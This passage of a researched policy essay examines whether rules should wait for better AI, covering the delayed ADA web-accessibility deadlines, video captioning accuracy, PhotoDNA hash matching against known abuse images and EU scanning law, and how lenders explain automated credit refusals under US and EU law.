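| Form box without a label | 48.2% | Attach a label in the code |
| Link without text | 45.4% | Name the destination |
| Button without text | 29.6% | Name the action |
| Page language not stated | 15.8% | Add a language code |

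At least two of these errors became more common the following year. Cutmore's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* reports low contrast on 83.9% of home pages and unlabelled form boxes on 51%.

These errors are mostly easy to fix, so their prevalence doesn't show that the standard is too hard. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, an essay on the 2026 results, says proven technical solutions are readily available and attributes the lack of progress largely to other priorities. In 2025, home pages on American .gov addresses averaged 19.6 detected errors, compared with 51 for the whole sample.

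The survey cannot show that full compliance is equally easy, because it covers only home pages and software misses many problems. For instance, an image with the alternative text "image" technically has a description, but it doesn't tell a blind reader what the image shows.

### The Department's case for delay

On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice (2026) issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The rule moved the deadlines to 26 April 2027 for larger governments and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts.

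The Department wrote that it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. It said that advanced technology such as generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of ...", so governments would have to do more of the work manually, and many lacked the staff. It concluded that the deadlines were infeasible, and cited the legal principle that "no one is bound to do what is impossible".

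The statement about AI may well have been correct. The Department's main evidence was a letter from a congressman, whom it did not name, saying that current tools could not reliably convert science, technology, engineering and mathematics material in bulk without human oversight. But the rule allows human oversight, and it allows people to do the whole job. The Department acknowledged that manual work was the alternative and mentioned governments that already complied. Its argument is therefore about cost and lead time, and the word "impossible" overstates it.

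The comparison with 2024 is also weaker than it looks. The Department said then that more tools existed than in 2010, and that was still true in 2026. The National Federation of the Blind argues that the 2024 rule never relied on any particular invention arriving before the deadline. If officials had privately expected AI to do much of the work, its slow progress could justify revising the timetable, but the existing methods would still work.

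The Department gave several other reasons:

- Private citizens can sue under the ADA, and a government that loses may have to pay their lawyers.
- The official text of WCAG 2.1 links to explanatory pages that can change without notice, which the Department said left governments unsure what they had to do.
- Governments increasingly publish material made with generative AI, which may itself be inaccessible.

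The Federation replies that the rule names the June 2018 version of WCAG and does not automatically adopt later ones. It also points out that AI image generators often supply no alternative text, but that an employee can add some without special equipment. A town that chooses a tool with this defect has a reason to check its output, but hardly a reason to postpone the standard.

The Department estimated that a year's delay would save $2.775 billion over ten years, after discounting future costs at 7% a year. Postponing the initial cost of $16.9 billion by a year saves about $1.0 billion. The other $1.7 billion comes from how the Department counted. It kept the ten-year period fixed while the work started later, so a year of upkeep dropped out. Governments save that money by going a year without maintaining accessible sites. The Department said it could not quantify what disabled people would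 lose. The Federation adds that the calculation assumes governments spend nothing in the first year, although many had already spent money preparing for the original deadline.

### Documents, equations and small staffs

Governments have a harder job than the list of common errors suggests. A council may have thousands of PDF files, some of them scans that a screen reader cannot read. To repair a scanned report, an employee has to turn the picture into text, correct it, mark the headings, put the columns in order and describe the charts. Software can do some of this, but somebody has to check the result.

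Mathematics is harder still to make accessible. A screen reader needs the structure of an equation, such as what belongs above and below a fraction line. Authors can supply it with MathML, a code for mathematical notation that dates from the 1990s. This is manageable for a new page, but converting years of handwritten lecture notes requires somebody who understands the mathematics, and a university may not have enough such people to finish in two years. The objection about time is therefore serious, even though the method exists.

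The parallel rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) covers organisations that receive HHS funding, such as hospitals and clinics. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), which postponed that rule, gives more evidence of practical difficulties. Community health centres told HHS they were having trouble with documents and with making sites work by keyboard alone. Some needed outside contractors who could not promise a finishing date.

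HHS also cites a survey by the National Association of Counties. The counties that responded found PDF repair slow and costly, and did not know how officials would measure compliance. They said the Justice Department's 2024 cost estimate was accurate or too high, but that the work still cost more than they had budgeted. This is a claim about money, and the evidence for it is limited because only 18 of more than 3,000 counties responded.

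The National League of Cities reported that one city of about 275,000 people would need 1,300 staff hours for training, auditing, overseeing repairs, and support and enforcement. That is roughly eight months of work for one full-time employee, which seems affordable for a city of that size, although it does not include the repairs themselves. Small towns have a better case for delay. The League said that over 16,000 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents and may have budgets of $2 million or less. It had heard estimates of up to $70,000 a year, which would be 3.5% of a $2 million budget. But the League did not say what size of town the estimates were for, and these towns already had until 2027 under the original rule.

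The Justice Department's 2024 analysis estimated that compliance would cost governments, including small ones, less than 1% of their revenues on average. That is below the revenue threshold OSHA uses for industries, but because it is an average, some towns could still struggle.

School associations also warned that districts in a hurry might tick boxes to satisfy the deadline without making their sites much easier to use. This is a reasonable argument for more time. But the counties and cities had also suggested narrower measures, including exemptions for places with fewer than 10,000 people and a period to fix problems before a finding of violation. The Department could also have set a later date for complicated mathematical documents alone. Instead it postponed the whole standard, including simple fixes such as darkening grey text.

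### Exceptions and the undue-burden defence

The 2024 rule exempts many existing government documents, unless people still need them to apply for or take part in a service. It also exempts old social media posts and some password-protected documents about individuals. A small failure that makes no real difference to a disabled person's access does not count as a violation. Anyone who objects that a city would have to fix every old PDF in its archive is therefore objecting to a stricter rule than the one the Department adopted.

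For material the rule does cover, the ADA regulations excuse a government from any step that would fundamentally alter a service or impose "undue financial and administrative burdens". To claim this exception, the head of the government body, or someone the head appoints, must consider all the resources available for the service and put the reasons in writing. The government must prove the burden if someone challenges the claim, and must still provide as much access as it can.

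Suppose a small college has 2,000 pages of scanned physics notes and one employee who can convert them. The college might be able to show that converting them all by the deadline would be an undue burden. It would still have to convert the pages that a blind student needs this term, if it can. The undue burden defence also would not excuse an unlabelled field on the college's application form.

The Justice Department argued that assessing and documenting an undue burden defence would distract governments from improving their websites. HHS feared that so many organisations would claim the defence that nobody would know which sites had to comply. These concerns have some merit, because having thousands of small towns write separate legal justifications would be a wasteful way to set a realistic deadline. The National Federation of the Blind answers that each organisation has to work out whether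 it has a defence before it decides what to repair, and that the same question will return when the new deadline arrives. A postponement also gives more time to governments that could never have shown an undue burden.

### Objections to the delay, and the rule in late 2026

In 2025, accessibility organisations told the government that even the most complex learning technology could be accessible, especially if its designers planned for this from the start. The Justice Department replied that this did not show governments could do it by the deadline. The reply was right about lead time, but it left open whether the most complex material could be made accessible at all.

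Other groups objected to how the Department made the decision. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN 2026) said the Department had favoured governments' requests and failed to analyse the costs to disabled people, who use these sites to register to vote or claim benefits. The American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD 2026) said officials had more than a year to consult the public before deciding. Braille Monitor (2026), the Federation's magazine, called the delay unnecessary and said it hurt everyone involved.

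The Department suggested that disabled people could ask for accessible copies of documents in the meantime. In its complaint, the Federation cites a law student who waited six to eight weeks for accessible materials for one class and had to pay half the cost. The Federation also notes that the original deadline would have covered larger governments' websites during the November 2026 midterm elections.

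The Federation sued both departments on 21 May 2026, arguing that they had skipped the required public consultation and had not properly considered the harm. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* that the Justice Department's new dates still stood at the end of November. The HHS dates are 11 May 2027 for organisations with at least 15 employees and 10 May 2028 for smaller ones.

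Either rule could still change. The Justice Department said it might propose amendments during the extra year, and it left open a further delay. Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration Sued Over Delay Of Accessibility Rules* (2026) reports that HHS plans to reconsider its rule's "substantive requirements". The Justice Department never stated how reliable AI would have to become, or on what kinds of content, so nobody can test whether the technology it was waiting for has arrived. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, warns that even the extended timetable is now tight, because governments buy much of their software from outside suppliers.

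### Captions

WCAG also requires captions for recorded video and, at level AA, for live video. Captions must include the speech and any other sounds needed to understand what is happening, such as an alarm. For a recording, a captioner types the words or corrects a draft, then times each line to match the sound. At a live event, a trained stenographer can type shorthand that a computer turns into text almost at once.

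Automatic speech recognition is much cheaper, but it makes mistakes. Engineers usually measure them by the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

A caption's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Captioning companies often promise 99% accuracy, or an error rate of about 1%. A lecturer speaking 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in an hour, so a 1% rate means 90 errors and a 10% rate means 900.

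Error rates in automatic speech recognition vary a great deal between speakers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large technology companies on recorded interviews and found average error rates of 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Newer systems are much better, but a low average error rate can still include serious mistakes, because dropping "not" from a medical instruction counts as one error, the same as dropping "the".

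WCAG sets no numerical limit on errors, but the World Wide Web Consortium advises that automatic captions are insufficient unless somebody confirms that they are accurate. Software can help by producing a draft for a person to correct, but it isn't necessary. Commercial services have commonly charged between about one and several dollars a minute for human captioning. At $2 a minute, captioning an hour's lecture costs $120.

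The National Association of the Deaf sued Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2015 because many of their free online lectures had no captions or had captions too inaccurate to follow. Both universities asked the court to dismiss the cases or pause them until the Justice Department had finished its web accessibility rules. The Department opposed the pause, and the court refused it in 2016. The Department withdrew the rulemaking a year later.

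Harvard settled in 2019 and MIT in 2020. Both agreed to caption new videos and to caption many older ones on request, so they did not have to caption the whole backlog at once. Because the cases settled, no court decided exactly how accurate the captions had to be. But the universities could use human captioners to carry out the agreements, whether or not speech recognition improved.

The cost of captioning a backlog can still lead an institution to withdraw it. In 2016 the Justice Department found that many of the free online recordings from the University of California, Berkeley, were inaccessible, partly because they lacked proper captions. The next year Berkeley removed more than 20,000 video and audio recordings from public view. If each had lasted 50 minutes, captioning them all at $2 a minute would have cost about $2 million. The removal took the lectures away from everyone else without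 helping deaf people. In 2022 Berkeley agreed with the Department to make its future online content accessible, along with most of what it already had online.

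## Could platforms block known illegal images before AI could judge content?

According to the computer scientist Hany Farid, US Attorney General John Ashcroft asked technology executives in 2003 to propose a way to remove child sexual abuse images from their services. By 2008 the companies still had no shared system. That year Farid, then at Dartmouth College, began working on the problem with Microsoft, which was using the resulting program, PhotoDNA, within about a year.

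PhotoDNA checks whether a picture is a copy of one that somebody has already identified as illegal, but it cannot tell whether a picture shows abuse. This technique, called hash matching, recognises copies of known files by comparing short numerical fingerprints, or hashes. It works well against abuse images because people keep sharing the same ones for years. In his 2019 testimony to Congress, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid credits PhotoDNA with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports received in 2018 by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

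The companies had been struggling to separate abuse from acceptable photographs without slowing their services down, according to The Dartmouth's *Facebook chooses Farid's photo-recognition tool* (2011). Farid told the newspaper that his idea was to "go after the things you have seen before", which was an easier task. In *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM* (CSAM means child sexual abuse material), he calls identifying every kind of abuse image "not technically feasible".

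### How hash matching works

The simplest kind of fingerprint is an exact one, a short string of characters that a program calculates from all the data in a file. Two identical files always produce the same string, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. This is a serious weakness on the internet, because many services automatically resize photographs when people post them. The resized copy looks the same to a person, but its exact fingerprint no longer matches the original's.

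A robust fingerprint, also called a perceptual hash, describes roughly what the picture looks like. Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's full method, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructs it from the available information:

1. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides the small picture into 36 overlapping squares.
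3. In each square it measures how strongly the brightness rises and falls, across and down, and records four numbers between 0 and 255.
4. The resulting 144 numbers are the fingerprint.

Resizing makes little difference because the program shrinks every picture to the same size. Compression mostly disturbs fine detail, and the shrinking removes most of that detail.

Two copies of a photograph will still have slightly different fingerprints, so the program has to measure how far apart they are. The usual measure is

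d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²]

where a₁ to a₁₄₄ are the numbers for one picture and b₁ to b₁₄₄ those for the other. Identical fingerprints have a distance of 0. If every number differs by 5, the distance is 60, and if every number differs by 10, it is 120.

Someone then has to choose the greatest distance that counts as a match. Steinebach knows of no official threshold, and tested several on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. These are the results for copies he resaved with ordinary JPEG compression.

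| Greatest distance allowed | Copies recognised |
|---|---|
| 25 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 47.6% |
| 75 | 75.8% |
| 100 | 90.6% |

A looser threshold misses fewer copies but wrongly matches more unrelated photographs. *PHASER*, a study of fingerprinting tools for forensic work, cites earlier research suggesting that examiners could perhaps accept missing 1% of copies, but that a false positive rate of 1% would be excessive. On a service with a billion uploads a day, a 1% false positive rate would flag about ten million innocent pictures daily.

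### Did the companies do nothing for five years?

Farid told Congress that between 2003 and 2008 the companies "did nothing", and that the obstacle was always a lack of will, not of technology. He helped build the tool and has criticised the industry ever since, so his account is worth comparing with what the companies and Congress recorded at the time.

AOL, then one of the largest American internet providers, was already blocking known images. Ryan (2007), an AOL lawyer, testified in *Sex Crimes and the Internet* that the company had started "four years ago", which would be about 2003. AOL stored a digital signature of each abuse image it found and stopped anyone from emailing a file with a matching signature. The signatures probably matched only exact copies, so a resized image would have got through.

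Reitinger (2006), in *Making the Internet Safe for Kids*, told Congress that Microsoft ran a filter over images uploaded to some of its MSN services, and that staff reviewed the flagged images and reported apparent abuse to NCMEC. Farid's claim of "nothing" is therefore unfair to at least two companies, although he is right that the industry had no shared system.

The companies had also thought of targeting known images before Farid suggested it. His later essay dates their joint body, the Technology Coalition, to 2003, but Microsoft (2006) announced its creation on 27 June 2006, with AOL, EarthLink, United Online and Yahoo as the other members. Under the plan described in CBS News' *Internet Providers To Fight Child Porn*, NCMEC would collect known images and calculate a signature for each with a common formula, and each company would scan for matches. The members hoped to have the database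 by the end of the year and planned to test whether cropping a picture would change its signature. By 2006 they had the right approach and knew its main technical weakness, but when Farid met them in 2008 they still had no fingerprint robust enough to fix it.

They also faced a legal problem. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Sexual Exploitation of Children Over the Internet* (2007), a bipartisan staff report, found that the law did not explicitly authorise NCMEC to share its fingerprints with internet companies, whose own collections were a fraction of the size. The staff also wanted legal protection for the companies, since searching for illegal images might expose them to charges of possessing or distributing the material. Congress addressed both problems in the PROTECT Our Children Act of October 2008. Part of the delay therefore depended on Congress, and more computer science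 research would not have shortened that part.

It is harder to establish whether the companies also deliberately delayed. Farid believes they feared that success with abuse images would leave them no excuse for tolerating other harmful content, but this is his opinion, and he cites no evidence comparable to the internal Ford document about the company's "public posture". Business Recorder's *US firms commit cash and know-how to protect children online* (2006) called the coalition an apparent attempt to sap momentum from congressional hearings. However, those hearings were about making companies keep records of what people did online, not about making them block images.

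No government had proposed a rule with a deadline. American law required companies to report abuse images they came across, but not to look for them, and Ashcroft's request, as Farid reports it, was open-ended. AOL's filter suggests that if a rule had required companies to block identical copies of listed files, they could have complied in 2003 using the images they had found themselves. They would have needed a new product to block resized copies, but researchers had been working on robust fingerprints since the early 2000s, and Farid says in *Platform Accountability* that a small team built, tested and deployed PhotoDNA in under a year. The need for a new product justified some lead time, but it was a poor reason to wait until AI could understand photographs.

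The case against the companies is stronger after 2009, because they could no longer say they were waiting for the technology to be invented. That December, Microsoft (2009) donated PhotoDNA to NCMEC, which offered it free to other services. The program needed little computing power to fingerprint images. Farid told The Dartmouth that each fingerprint took four milliseconds, so one computer could produce about 20 million a day and 50 computers could produce a billion, although comparing them with the list would take additional work. Yet no outside service adopted PhotoDNA until Facebook did in May 2011, and according to Farid it took years of "pressure, begging, and pleading" to bring in many of the others.

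### Judging images that nobody has identified

Hash matching cannot identify an illegal picture that is not already on a list. To identify new ones, software has to judge what they show, and sometimes why somebody took them.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that AI might be able to handle hate speech in five to ten years. Farid presents this as a promise about content moderation in general. Zuckerberg's caution about hate speech was reasonable, because the same word can be an insult or a quotation. He was not asking to postpone the blocking of known images, which Facebook had already been doing for seven years. A legislator would be wrong to conclude from his estimate that every rule about illegal content had to wait until 2028.

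Farid argued against waiting with a calculation. Facebook's chief technology officer had recently shown off a system that told pictures of broccoli from pictures of marijuana with an average accuracy of 91%. At a billion uploads a day, a 9% error rate gives

1,000,000,000 × 0.09 = 90,000,000 errors a day.

For PhotoDNA, Farid gave an "expected error rate" of about one in 50 billion:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000,000 = 0.02 errors a day, or one every 50 days.

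The arithmetic is correct, but the two rates measure different things. The 91% is the share of pictures that a program sorted correctly in one demonstration, so the other 9% includes both marijuana that it missed and broccoli that it wrongly flagged. Applying the 91% to a billion uploads assumes that the average upload is as hard to judge as those pictures. The figure is also from 2019, and AI has improved greatly since then, so it is not a sound basis for estimating what a classifier can do in 2026.

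The figure for PhotoDNA appears to cover only false positives, not the copies that the program fails to recognise. In Steinebach's test with a threshold of 100, it missed about 9% of recompressed copies. Farid also doesn't say whether he means one error per 50 billion uploads or per 50 billion comparisons. The difference is large, because a service compares each upload with every fingerprint on its list. With a million fingerprints, a billion uploads a day would require a million billion comparisons, and one error per 50 billion comparisons would produce 20,000 false matches a day.

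Nobody has independently confirmed the rate. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 statement by Farid that did not explain how he got it. The European Commission repeated the number in 2023 as an estimate "based on testing". When the two researchers tested PhotoDNA on ordinary, unaltered photographs, they found different pictures with closely matching fingerprints. They concluded that using it at scale would inevitably produce a substantial number of false positives.

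Farid made a more modest claim in 2011, when he told The Dartmouth that Microsoft had scanned a billion images without a single false positive. When a test of n items finds no errors, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, which here means fewer than one error in 333 million. At a billion uploads a day, that would allow up to three false matches daily. A company could easily have an employee check three pictures before it reported anyone to the police, and could probably manage thousands, but it could not check ninety million. Farid's conclusion about known images therefore holds even if his error rate for PhotoDNA is much too optimistic.

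### Who controls the list

The software will match any image somebody puts on the list. It works just as well on a news photograph or a cartoon of a president, and nobody can tell from the 144 numbers which of these the original was. In 2016, Farid and the Counter Extremism Project announced a similar tool that recognises extremist images, video and audio, according to the organisation's *Tech Companies Fail to Curb Online Abuses*.

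Civil-liberties groups and many security researchers object to scanning private messages because it searches everybody's correspondence, although hardly any of the senders are suspected of a crime. They also object that people who know a machine checks their messages may hold back lawful things they would otherwise have said. Once the system exists, a government that wanted to find people circulating a leaked document or a protest leaflet would only have to add entries to a list, and it could do so secretly. The critics worry most about scanning on the user's own device, which some governments have proposed for encrypted messages.

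The public also cannot easily check for misuse. Possessing the original pictures is illegal, so outsiders cannot inspect what the fingerprints stand for. *Perceptual hashing technology*, a technical report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, acknowledges that users of the technique have to trust databases that may be difficult to scrutinise. PhotoDNA's method is secret, which makes a match harder to contest. The accusation is so serious that even a brief investigation can do lasting damage to an innocent person.

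Scanning has remained voluntary in the United States partly for legal reasons. If the government forced companies to scan, courts might treat them as government agents, whose searches generally require a warrant.

Farid replies that services already remove plenty of lawful material, such as adult pornography, when it suits their business, and that societies restrict some speech offline without this leading to censorship. In his later essay he adds a powerful argument, that the children in the pictures have a claim to privacy. The comparison with adult pornography is less convincing, because a company enforcing its own rules on public posts is different from one searching private messages on behalf of a state. Independent audits of the lists and human review of every match would answer some of the objections. But someone who opposes searching without suspicion would still object to a perfectly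 accurate system that every company could adopt immediately, because they question whether such a rule would be right.

### Video, generated images and European law in 2026

Fingerprints also work for video. A program can, for example, fingerprint individual frames and compare the sequence. Facebook released free software for matching images and videos in August 2019, and Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested it for the Australian Federal Police in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*. But in 2023 Farid told the Senate that technology companies still had no industry-wide system for video comparable to PhotoDNA. The companies had suitable software by then but lacked agreement on a common format and a shared list.

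AI-generated abuse images are harder to block because a person with an image generator can make a new picture every time, and no list will contain it until somebody finds it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles one of the main lists, confirmed 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same months of 2024. Matching can stop people from recirculating such files once they are listed, but detecting them the first time requires a classifier or a person.

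Companies now use classifiers to detect abuse in unfamiliar images. Since 2018, Google has offered other organisations one that ranks these images so that human reviewers see the most likely abuse first. Ranking is a sensible use because a mistake wastes some of a reviewer's time but does not by itself lead to an accusation. Even a classifier that was right 99.9% of the time would make a million mistakes in a billion uploads.

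Some mistakes also come from missing context, which better image recognition won't supply. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had flagged photographs a father had taken of his small son's genitals for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. The classifier may have correctly identified what the photographs showed, but it had no information about why he had taken them.

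The distinction between known and new images also comes up in the European Union's negotiations. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies that want to scan them voluntarily need a legal exemption, which lapsed in April 2026. According to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*, the Parliament had rejected an extension without judicial review, but then accepted that court approval would be difficult to impose and asked only that encrypted messages stay outside the exemption. In July, the EU restored the exemption until April 2028.

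A permanent law is still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of it. By late November, they had not agreed whether companies may scan for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. They also had not agreed whether scanning must be limited to specific targets and approved by a judge. The next round of talks is on 8 December 2026.

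## Does explaining an automated refusal require new AI research?

Many lenders use statistical models to decide who gets credit, and some of these models have inner workings too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers have spent years trying to make them understandable and have not finished. But a rejected applicant mainly needs to know the reasons for that one decision, which is a much smaller question than how the whole model works. American and European law both focus on the smaller question, and lenders could answer it long before they had neural networks.

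### What American lenders must disclose

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added a duty to explain refusals in 1976. According to the Act's text on govinfo, the US government's document service, a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account and refusing to raise a credit limit.

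Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. But it "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation. A notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The CFPB also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

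The commentary is stricter about accuracy. Every reason must be a factor the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily, the lender has to list it in the notice, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, adds duties when lenders use information from outside sources. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a borrower refused over rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. A lender that tells an applicant a credit report played a part must still give the specific reasons for the refusal, such as unpaid debts listed in the report.

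### What the EU's highest court required

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The agency told her it had given some of her personal data "equal weighting", and sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, so the dispute was about its willingness to explain the assessment rather than its ability to do so.

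An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive much more information, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and other scores the agency had calculated with the same rule over a year.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a position between these. It held that the woman who was refused could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because an ordinary person could not use either. The court added that a company must still explain the calculation when it is complex.

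The judges also said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They left that decision to the national court and did not rule that such an explanation is always enough. The explanation also has to fit the assessment that the phone company actually used, so Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy the law by explaining the favourable score it had sent her.

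If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary, says people must be able to understand how a company used their data as well as which data it used. This goes further than American law, which lets the lender leave out the "how". (The EU's AI Act also classes most credit scoring as high-risk, on a separate timetable.)

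### Explaining one decision and understanding a whole network

A neural network turns an applicant's details into numbers, multiplies them by numbers learned from past cases, and repeats this through many layers until it produces a score. To understand the whole network, researchers have to work out what the intermediate numbers represent and how they interact for every kind of input. For large networks, this is still an open research problem.

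Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list the technical difficulty of explaining complex systems among four barriers to a right to explanation. They answer that people want explanations so they can understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic. They also write that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's judges disagreed on that point in 2025 but accepted much of the practical argument.

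### Reasons from a points-based scorecard

Lenders have used scorecards since the late 1950s. An analyst looks at past loans, finds which facts about borrowers were associated with repayment, and gives each fact points. The analyst usually does this with a statistical method called logistic regression. The lender then adds up a new applicant's points and refuses the loan if the total is below a cut-off.

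Here is an invented scorecard with four factors and a cut-off of 110.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 60. One: 35. Two or more: 10 |
| Share of available credit in use | Under 30%: 50. 30–59%: 35. 60–79%: 20. 80% or more: 5 |
| Years in current job | Under 1: 10. 1–4: 20. 5 or more: 30 |
| Yearly income | Under $25,000: 10. $25,000–$39,999: 25. $40,000 or more: 40 |

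An applicant has missed one payment, uses 85% of her available credit, has held the same job for three years and earns $32,000. Her score is 35 + 5 + 20 + 25 = 85, so the lender refuses her.

The lender can choose the reasons using either of two methods in the CFPB's commentary. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Points lost |
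|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Missed payments | 35 | 42 | 7 |
| Income | 25 | 23 | none |
| Years in job | 20 | 17 | none |

Her heavy use of credit lowered her score the most, followed by the missed payment. She scored slightly better on income and job length than people who passed, so neither is a reason for the refusal. The notice would list "proportion of available credit in use" and "recent missed payments".

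The other method compares her with all applicants, including those who passed easily. If their averages were 33 points for credit use, 44 for missed payments, 28 for income and 21 for job length, she would fall short by 28, 9, 3 and 1 points. Credit use and missed payments are still the top two reasons, but the lender now has to judge whether a three-point gap on income is large enough to mention.

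A spreadsheet can do all of this. The existing method is clearly sufficient for American lenders that use scorecards, since the regulator's commentary explains how to apply it. A European lender would have to add a sentence or two about how it used the data, for instance that it gives fewer points to people close to their credit limits.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. To say this, the bank needs to run the model on altered versions of the application, but it does not need to describe the model's inner workings.

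The method looks for the smallest change that produces the wanted result. In mathematical terms, it searches for the altered record x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real record, f(x′) is the model's result for the altered one and y′ is the result the applicant wants. The first part of the expression is a penalty for getting the wrong result, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice a computer keeps raising λ until the altered record gives a result close enough to y′. The second part, d, measures how far the altered record is from the real one:

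d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + …

Each term is the change in one factor divided by that factor's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ on it. Without the division, a $1,000 rise in income would count as a thousand times larger than one extra year in a job.

For the applicant with 85 points, let f be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so y′ is 1. The penalty is then zero for any record the lender would approve and as large as necessary for any it would refuse, so the problem is to find the nearest record with at least 110 points. Suppose the MADs are 20 percentage points of credit use, one missed payment, two years in a job and $10,000 of income.

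| Change to her record | Distance | New score |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 1/1 = 1.0 | 110 |
| Income of $40,000 and 79% of credit in use | 8,000/10,000 + 6/20 = 1.1 | 115 |
| 59% of credit in use | 26/20 = 1.3 | 115 |
| Five years in the job and 79% of credit in use | 2/2 + 6/20 = 1.3 | 110 |

The formula picks the first change because it has the shortest distance. That change is not much help to her, since she can't undo a missed payment and can only wait for it to become more than two years old. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what each person can change. The third is probably the most practical here. The lender could tell her that she was using 85% of her available credit, and that it would have approved her at 59% if everything else had stayed the same.

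Several counterfactuals can be true at once because there are several ways to pass, though this is sometimes presented as a flaw. It does allow a lender that wants to hide its reliance on an embarrassing factor to pick a counterfactual that leaves that factor out.

This matters for American law because a lender that sent only one of these rows might name a factor that wasn't a principal reason, or omit one that was. The fourth row includes her time in the job, although she scored better on that than most people who barely passed. The first row omits credit use, her biggest problem. A counterfactual therefore fits the European duty, as the judges described it, better than the American one, and American lenders would still need a ranked list of reasons.

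### Do interpretable models lose accuracy?

Lenders can also avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each result. The usual objection is that such models predict less accurately than opaque ones, so the public would get explanations but worse decisions.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth for most structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and debts. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but has no data behind it and no scale on its axes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy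 by at most 1%. Her team gained more by using readable models to find mistakes in the records, which dated back to the 1890s.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, working with Google and several universities, released the records of more than 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes for a competition. Entrants had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments, and the organisers expected them to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team instead built a readable model that grouped 23 facts about each applicant into ten smaller scores and combined those. The team reported that all the models it tried, from neural networks to traditional statistical models, were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy.

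The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, to give risk scores from 1 to 10. The company that owns it keeps the calculation secret.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with much simpler predictions, using records from Broward County, Florida. For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, they paid 400 people online to read 50 short descriptions of defendants each and guess who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid's statistical model, which used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, was right 67% of the time. Rudin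 likewise reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS.

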